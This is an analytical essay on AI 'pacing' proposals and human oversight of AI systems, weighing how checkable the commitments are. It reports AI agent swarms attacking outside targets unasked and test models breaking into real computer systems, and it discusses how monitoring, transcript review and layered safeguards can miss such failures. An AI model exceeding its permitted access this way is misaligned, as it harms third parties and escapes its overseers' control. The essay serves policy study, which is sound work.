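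Some of the ambiguity was useful for gathering signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz endorsed the letter and reprinted a critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. Soares complained that readers could take "address emerging risks" to mean the security breaches of that summer, while signatories could mean machines that replace humanity. He also called "pace" a weasel-word and wanted the letter to mention an option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed that the passage about risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right choice, because many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop".

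The signatories' comments suggest that he was right. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought people might urgently want an international slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee signed but said he opposed stopping. One of them would probably not have signed a more precise letter.

Andrew Jordan and Timothy O'Riordan made a similar observation about the precautionary principle in 1999. Ahteensuu reports that they thought it would stay politically potent only as long as it remained ill-defined. They also noted the drawback that any government, however poorly it protects the environment, can acknowledge such a principle. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter, but their endorsements did not commit either company to any particular limit on its speed.

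Other writers soon tried to be more specific. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, complained that "'pacing' is vague". They proposed that the government set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks, then encourage companies to move resources from that research into safety work and wider use of existing AI. They did not say where the thresholds should lie. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, defined pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Under this definition, observers have something to measure once someone chooses the level and a test for it.

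### Amodei's September essay

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he believed had greatly accelerated progress since about that summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

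He proposed three steps. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. An outsider could find out whether the evaluators had arrived and ask them what access they had. The other two steps offered nothing comparable to check. They were proposals for other people to negotiate, and the limit on progress had no number.

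Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He did not mean a halt to training. "Adequate" does not specify how much time to take, which is the same gap that Bodansky found in the precautionary principle. But Amodei did give a rough goal of an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, which he believed could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. He thought slowing down in 2023 would not have been useful, and compared studying that year's models to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought the time would be useful now because current models are capable enough for researchers to see what goes wrong.

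Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other company leaders responded warmly. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down.

In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. This is the episode's best evidence for the vagueness charge. The essay had set no limit on Anthropic's speed, and Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast". Readers could find the company's conduct hard to reconcile with its leader's advice, but they could not show that it had broken a promise.

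### The November proposals

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit, quoted at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is the most specific. After a company developed a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", nobody could use that model to enhance future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

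This proposal is much more concrete than the July letter. It specifies a threat (AI models that build their successors without human understanding), an action that an inspector can measure in days, and a legal command. Some of its terms still need to be defined. An agency would have to decide how much better a model must be to count as "significantly" better. It would also have to decide which uses of AI enhance a future model, since Amodei points out that companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. Another of his proposals would let the government block models that pose an "unacceptable risk", subject to a well-defined administrative process. Observers could check whether officials had followed the process, but they might never agree on which risks were acceptable.

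The proposal also became narrower as it became more precise. The July letter covered "emerging risks" of every kind, and a general slowdown would give people more time to deal with most of them. A ban on using a new model for AI research during its first 60 days does nothing directly to stop a criminal from misusing the model once it is on sale.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of its own as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and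 largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

Journalists and competitors cannot see whether Anthropic's researchers are using a model on its tenth day. This is a problem of access, not vagueness, because an evaluator inside the company could look for evidence of that use.

Once Amodei had specified the length of the wait, forecasters could estimate its effect. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, did so with the group's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

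| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

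All these estimates come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume, generously in his view, that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Still, nobody could have made such a calculation about "adequate time". Critics could now argue that a measure fell short of its author's goal and estimate by how much.

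### Disagreements that precision does not settle

Lifland objects mostly to the substance of Amodei's proposals, not to their clarity. He supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and considers the waiting period promising but too short. He believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks a domestic slowdown is too short and an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

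Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is a practical case of Sunstein's problem, since caution about AI is a reason to stop and caution about authoritarian power is a reason to continue. Neither man is paralysed, because each has a view about which danger is worse and what would reduce it. They could still disagree about that even if they agreed on the wording of every clause.

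Häggström also understands the 14-day commitment but finds it hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50. After reading the November essay he changed the figure to 85, and he thinks the driver needs to stop. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, separate a takeoff in self-improvement from the dangerous point. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by at most 84 days.

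One of Lifland's objections is about vagueness. He agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. An inspector would probably find it easier to measure computing power than to decide whether safety had kept up.

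Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, begins with the same worry, asking what it means to pace the frontier and which concrete steps companies must take. But he also disagrees with Amodei's belief that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even the high standards that Anthropic wants its competitors to match "woefully inadequate", so clearer standards of the same kind would not satisfy him.

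Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to exercise "reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees. The wording "reasonable care" is no more precise than "adequate time", but courts have been deciding for generations what reasonable care requires, while none has yet had to decide how much time is adequate for aligning an AI model. Sandin and his co-authors saw this kind of accumulated interpretation as an advantage of older rules.

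The political scientist Dave Karpf was more concerned with who would make such decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he granted that the September essay's suggestions sounded appealing "at a high enough level of abstraction". But he objected that they all benefited Anthropic, that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way, and that Amodei wanted the public to trust an industry to regulate itself. He also doubted that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would remain independent. A voluntary 14-day wait, however exact, does not answer his complaint, because Anthropic can change the number. A wait fixed by a law that Anthropic had not written would answer part of it.

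David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning regulation that serves an industry, or its largest companies, when it should restrain them. Karpf has a similar suspicion, though he wants tougher government enforcement. The accusation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the plan is empty, because a rule that requires nothing gives Anthropic little advantage over its competitors. But the plan's undefined terms could make capture easier. If an agency has to decide case by case which models are "significantly" more capable, the companies with the most influence over the agency will have the best chance of a favourable decision.

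## Whether human oversight can be checked

Human oversight ought to be easier to check than caution, because an inspector can at least find out whether a person was there. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes reliance on human oversight as nearly universal, and finds it in American policy, the European Union's AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and several international standards. But a person can be present and approve everything. Oversight protects people only if the overseer notices when the system goes wrong and can intervene in time.

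### What European law requires

The AI Act's rule on human oversight applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
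- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Companies do not have to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

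An inspector could test the stop button by pressing it. It would be harder to check that the overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, and people who know about a bias can still have it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no maximum reaction time. The measures only have to be "commensurate with the risks", which is as vague as Amodei's "adequate time".

The most exact requirement concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of the system's misidentifications. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the same resemblances fool both of them, both will confirm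 20 per cent, so the second checker adds nothing even though the arrangement still complies with the rule.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood think that texts like this one conflate control and oversight. They use "control" for technical and managerial means of preventing a failure, whether set up beforehand or applied while the system is running. Oversight mostly comes afterwards or at the level of policy, and it serves to detect failures, repair the damage and give people a reason to prevent the next one. A bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent payment, and oversight when it discovers the fraud the next day and reverses the payment. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control. If testers find a flaw before release, somebody still has to fix it.

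On these definitions, Article 14 requires control as well as oversight, since a stop button is a means of control, but it calls both oversight. The boundary also depends partly on how one describes the system, as Manheim and Homewood acknowledge. They give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can treat the inspector as overseeing the line or as a component of a larger system that contains its own control. Managers of two identical factories could therefore describe their supervision of the machines differently.

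Manheim and Homewood's complaint about the phrase "human in the loop" is more serious. In some systems, a person's only job is to approve a result that the computer has already determined, which gives an automated process only "a veneer of human oversight". In others, no person could oversee the process effectively. A car's fuel injection, for example, works too fast for a person to supervise. People may have time to read AI-written changes to a large program, but even the program's developers often do not understand what the changes will do, so Manheim and Homewood consider real-time oversight of them meaningless. Developers can test the code instead.

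Manheim and Homewood want companies to document when each method of supervision operates, which risks it addresses, what the humans do, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. They also want companies to argue that the method is sufficient for the risk. Without such an argument, they write, outsiders cannot distinguish a company's claims from "performative safety-washing". They grade companies on five levels, ranging from teams that do not define the risks to teams that publish their safeguards before using a system, even internally, and keep watching for new uses and risks.

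This is a good answer to the vagueness charge, since an auditor could check such a document line by line. But it also lends some support to the other charge, because oversight that meets Manheim and Homewood's standard is no longer fully generic. They hold that supervision exists to address particular risks, and their process takes threat models or failure modes as an input. They accept the consequence and advise against treating either oversight or control as sufficient for advanced AI, because it may create risks that nobody can identify beforehand.

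### Commitments made before their content

Governments still promise human control without defining it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

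An officer who approves each strike is involved in the decision, but so is one who approves a list of a thousand targets every morning, and arguably one who switches on an autonomous weapon and stays ready to switch it off. Neither country could show that the other had broken its promise, because nobody has settled which of these counts as being involved. The statements may still be a useful start, since diplomats now have a phrase to define.

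The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is further along. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. On 1 January, anyone with access will be able to check whether each company has an auditor, but the auditors may not have the standards until a month later.

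A month's wait does little harm, and hiring people takes time anyway, but a deadline will not fix the problem that Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks outside auditors can be valuable, but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies do not normally make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

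### What people do when they supervise AI

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm because everyone can point to the human who is supposed to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, that human may take the blame that belongs to the agency or the vendor. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to submit its case to public review, before it may use the algorithm.

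Later experiments support his doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates from résumés of controlled quality, with names and group memberships that signalled race. People who worked without AI, or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people also favoured that group, in up to 90 per cent of cases. They were free to ignore the recommendation, so by a loose standard a human was making every decision.

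*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports on a larger experiment with people who might do such work in their jobs. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected the results.

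One likely reason is that discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, while an overseer sees one applicant at a time. In follow-up interviews, professionals also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers found that overseers needed guidance on when to override the AI. So part of the failure may come from what employers tell overseers to look for, which better instructions could fix. The experiments also involved no real jobs or loans, and a loan officer who must answer for her decisions may be more careful. Still, an agency that wanted to rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination would need evidence that its staff do better than these professionals did.

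### Oversight inside an AI company

AI companies supervise their models partly by examining transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. There are far too many for people to read, so other AI models read most of them. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

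Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which the company disclosed in July. The scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of relevant transcripts. In August, staff assembling files for METR came across these transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

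The first scan missed break-ins because it never opened the transcripts that contained them. The wider search largely fixed this. It also found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, if each detection is independent.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a simpler lapse in coverage, which lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. The filters, which are meant to block help with biological weapons, are a form of control in Manheim and Homewood's sense. Overseeing them would have meant regularly checking that they were on. An inspector who read only the company's policies could easily have concluded that they were working.

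In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The argument rests on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Another is that, if such misalignment existed, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which comes close to claiming that nothing important is missing from the list.

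METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

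If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that Anthropic's oversight works, just as the sunrise is little evidence that the tribe's prayers work, and the reassurance will weaken as the models improve. Anyone who read only the public report would have overrated the monitoring, so publishing the report did not let outsiders check how good the monitoring was.

METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and said it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic had given METR other materials as well as an unredacted report. The access given for an "external review" can therefore differ even with the same company and reviewer in the same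 year, and a law that only required an external review would not specify how much access the reviewer must get.

### A duty that everyone has

Oversight can also fail because too many people are responsible for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in teams of AI agents, drawing on research about human bystanders who fail to help when others are present. They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, and compared how safe the results were.

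In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to reduce the cost.

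Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, and each programmer had one part of the software. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of five models tested, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with the next two models and 5 points or less with the other two. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried a range of remedies.

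| Remedy | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | Partial improvement with two models |
| Agents review each other's work | Unreliable |
| Reviewers must consider the safety of the whole system | Unreliable |
| Every programmer is personally responsible for the safety of the whole system | Unreliable |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
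| One programmer is safety lead and may change any file | Effective with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety specification and safety lead together | Effective with all five models |

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled software on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than a single agent. Across all the models, a single agent's software caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's, but only 4 points more once the researchers controlled for the three behaviours. The advantage of having a safety lead shrank similarly. But the 15-point gain from the written specification hardly changed, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification simply made the agents more cautious about their own parts of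 the software.

These figures probably warrant some caution because the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for everything it recorded, but it may have searched more thoroughly for neglect in runs that went badly.

The comparison between the safety lead and the shared duty is the most useful for the dispute over generic measures. Both involved similar instructions to make sure the whole system was safe and to fix problems even in somebody else's part, but the duty worked much better when one agent held it. In this case, specifying who must act helped, and Srinivasan and colleagues did not have to tell the lead what might go wrong with the software. An observer could also check whether the lead had done the job by looking for a test of the assembled system and a response to the results.

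However, every team knew that it should catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases, so the experiment does not show that a lead would notice a harm that nobody had mentioned. A third set of tasks came slightly closer to testing this. Teams wrote consulting proposals, including some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters, and an independent ethics lead had a much broader job. With Claude Opus 4.1, this lead raised the team's ethical score, as judged by another model, above that of a single agent. For most of the other models, the gap between the team and the single agent was smaller to begin with.

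The results also varied between tasks. When agents built a system to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. On that task, the three behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one model. The agents were all versions of Claude and all cooperative, so a human safety officer with a hostile manager may be less effective than these leads were.

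### Measuring oversight as detection

Advocates of oversight can answer the charge of vagueness by pointing to a way of measuring whether oversight works. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, and propose studying it with signal detection theory. Psychologists use this theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise, such as a tumour on an X-ray. Applied to oversight, it distinguishes between how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs (sensitivity) and how readily she reports an error when unsure (response bias).

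In an invented example, an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The overseer flags 70 per cent of the harmful actions (her hit rate) and 5 per cent of the harmless ones (her false-alarm rate).

| | Overseer raises an alarm | Overseer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

She misses 30 harmful actions and raises 495 false alarms. Only 70 of her 565 alarms, or about 12 per cent, are real, even though her false-alarm rate is only 5 per cent. After a few days, her colleagues may stop taking her alarms seriously.

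Overall accuracy would be a bad way to judge her. She is right about 9,475 actions, or just under 95 per cent, while a colleague who approves everything without looking is right about 99 per cent. His failure shows up in his hit rate, which is zero.

The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For this overseer, d′ = 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. Suppose her manager tells her to be more careful, so she starts to flag anything slightly suspicious. If her sensitivity stays the same, she can raise her hit rate to 90 per cent only by letting her false-alarm rate rise to about 19 per cent. She then catches 20 more harmful actions and raises some 1,360 more false alarms. The instruction has changed her response bias, while better tools or training might have improved her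 sensitivity. An outsider could work out how much good the instruction had done from the two rates, but not from the instruction alone.

The Joint Research Centre's result fits this framework too. If people follow discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, their hit rate and false-alarm rate for discrimination are about equal, and d′ is about zero. But to count hits, the researchers first had to decide which advice was discriminatory. Langer and her co-authors make the same point about unfairness in general. Anyone measuring how well people detect it must first choose a standard of fairness.

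Detection is also only one part of oversight, which Manheim and Homewood suggest scoring roughly as coverage × detection × remediation. If the overseer in the example sees 80 per cent of the agent's actions, catches 70 per cent of the harmful ones among them, and can stop or undo 90 per cent of what she catches, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5. She would prevent or repair about half of the harm, assuming that harmful actions are equally common among the actions she sees and those she doesn't, and that all do equal damage.

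### Time to intervene

Oversight has to be fast as well as accurate. Manheim and Homewood note that supervision fails when harm arrives sooner than people can understand the problem and react. A company can measure this reaction time with a drill. If staff need 20 seconds to see an alarm, 60 to understand it and 10 to halt the system, an agent that leaks 100 customer records a minute will leak 150 before it stops. An agent that deletes the whole database in five seconds will finish before anyone sees the alarm.

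A company can time its stop button without knowing what will cause a future failure, because halting the system can take the same time whether the trouble comes from a software bug, an outside attacker or a misaligned model. The stop button is therefore one of the better examples of a measure that is both generic and checkable, at least when the system does not interfere with it. But the company still needs a rough idea of how quickly harm could occur to decide whether 90 seconds is fast enough. The drill also starts with an alarm, so it does not measure how long a problem takes to detect. In Anthropic's January incident, about seven months passed before anyone knew there was a problem.

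The hit rate is harder to measure without assumptions about the cause. Testers have to know which actions are harmful, so they usually plant them. Suppose the overseer caught 70 per cent of the harmful actions in her test, all of which were attempts to copy customer data. In real use, half of the harmful actions are of that kind, and she still catches 70 per cent of them. The other half are of a kind she has never seen, and she catches 10 per cent of those, so her true hit rate is 40 per cent. Testers can get a more accurate figure by planting failures that the overseer and the people who trained her know nothing about, but somebody still has to think of those failures.

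## Assumptions hidden in measures meant for any danger

The overseer who catches 70 per cent of familiar failures but only 10 per cent of strange ones is a small example of the hidden-assumption charge. More generally, an overseer can stop a danger only if the danger leaves some trace in the transcripts she reads, and a waiting period helps only if researchers can find the problem in the extra weeks. Designers choose a mechanism with some dangers in mind. If all those dangers share a feature, the designers may not notice that the measure depends on it, much as some governments built their pandemic plans around influenza. The measure may then do little or nothing to stop a new kind of danger that lacks the feature.

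This argument gives good reason to think that no measure works against every danger. Few advocates would deny that, and theorists have proved a version of it for programs that detect unfamiliar inputs. But the argument does not show that new dangers usually get past existing measures. It is a reason to expect a generic measure to remove a smaller share of unforeseen risk than of known risk, but not to expect it to remove none. The difference depends on what the measure assumes and how often dangers violate that assumption, so critics have to make their case one measure at a time.

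### Safeguards on individual models

Most safeguards in AI development apply to one model at a time. A developer trains the model to behave well, tests it before release and monitors what it writes. These steps can catch many kinds of failure, including some that nobody predicted. But *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that they rest mostly on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as one powerful system.

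The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think AGI could instead emerge from a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this a patchwork AGI. In their example, a coordinating agent producing a financial report uses a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue and income figures, and a fourth to analyse the trends by running code. Together they can write a report that none could write alone. Businesses may favour such groups because they have little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist will do.

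If general intelligence arrived this way, developers could test every agent without finding a dangerous ability. It might also have no clear moment of arrival. A better coordinating program could suddenly make the whole network more capable without changing the other agents. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore monitor the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form.

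Part of the case for this scenario is out of date. In 2025, the researchers wrote that no model came close to the full range of human skills and that most could not handle software tasks longer than three hours. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. That makes a single AGI look less distant.

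Groups of agents can be unsafe long before they amount to an AGI. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents sometimes wrote far less safe software than a single agent using the same model. A hospital that had tested only the single agent would have badly overestimated the safety of those teams.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, write mainly about misuse. They object to the assumption, made by companies that train models to refuse harmful requests, that a model can recognise such requests. A phishing email may contain only a note that a project is due and a request to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To be sure that its model never writes a phishing email, a company would have to train it to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for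 accurate summaries of real news stories and then add the misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, where attackers use the output.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse requests for them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts several of their points but objects to the blanket claim. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill.

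AI agents have also weakened the phishing example since 2024. If one agent writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords, it has the context the chatbot lacked. An attacker could bring the problem back by giving each job to a different agent, so that none has the full context.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every model understood its context and obeyed its operator. It argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human interests, and people will have less power to correct them. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has less to fear from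 a general strike. People could lose their influence in this way even if each model passed every safety test.

A defender of model-level safeguards can reply that models that really served their users would warn them about this and help them resist while they still had votes and property. But a model can follow instructions and refuse harmful requests without giving that warning or help. People might also understand the danger and automate anyway, because a company that didn't would lose business to competitors that did. The argument is a forecast about institutions, and nobody has yet observed the whole process.

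A broad definition of harm can still exclude a danger. According to the National Law Review, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". This definition leaves the cause of the harm fairly open, but it excludes a gradual loss of influence, which doesn't arise from a single incident.

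The best defence of safeguards on individual models is that none of these critics wants to abandon them. Tomašev and colleagues keep them as one of four layers, along with market design, monitoring and regulation. Their proposal has agents trade with each other in a controlled environment, separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check the agents' outputs before those outputs affected the outside world.

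The researchers expect these layers to be robust if their failure modes are "largely uncorrelated". That is a big assumption, especially since they note that the agents may be copies of a single base model. Copies may work together more easily, but they also share any flaw in the base model.

### Safeguards that fail together

Defence in depth appeals to people who expect surprises, because a company can use it without knowing which failure will occur. It only needs safeguards that fail in different circumstances. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this condition matters. Suppose a company has ten safeguards, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10 per cent, the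 same as with one safeguard.

Real safeguards probably fall in between. Suppose a shared cause with a probability of 1 per cent defeats all ten safeguards, which otherwise fail independently. If each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time overall, its failure rate r without the shared cause satisfies 0.01 + 0.99r = 0.1, so r is about 0.091. The probability that n safeguards all fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × rⁿ.

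| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 10% |

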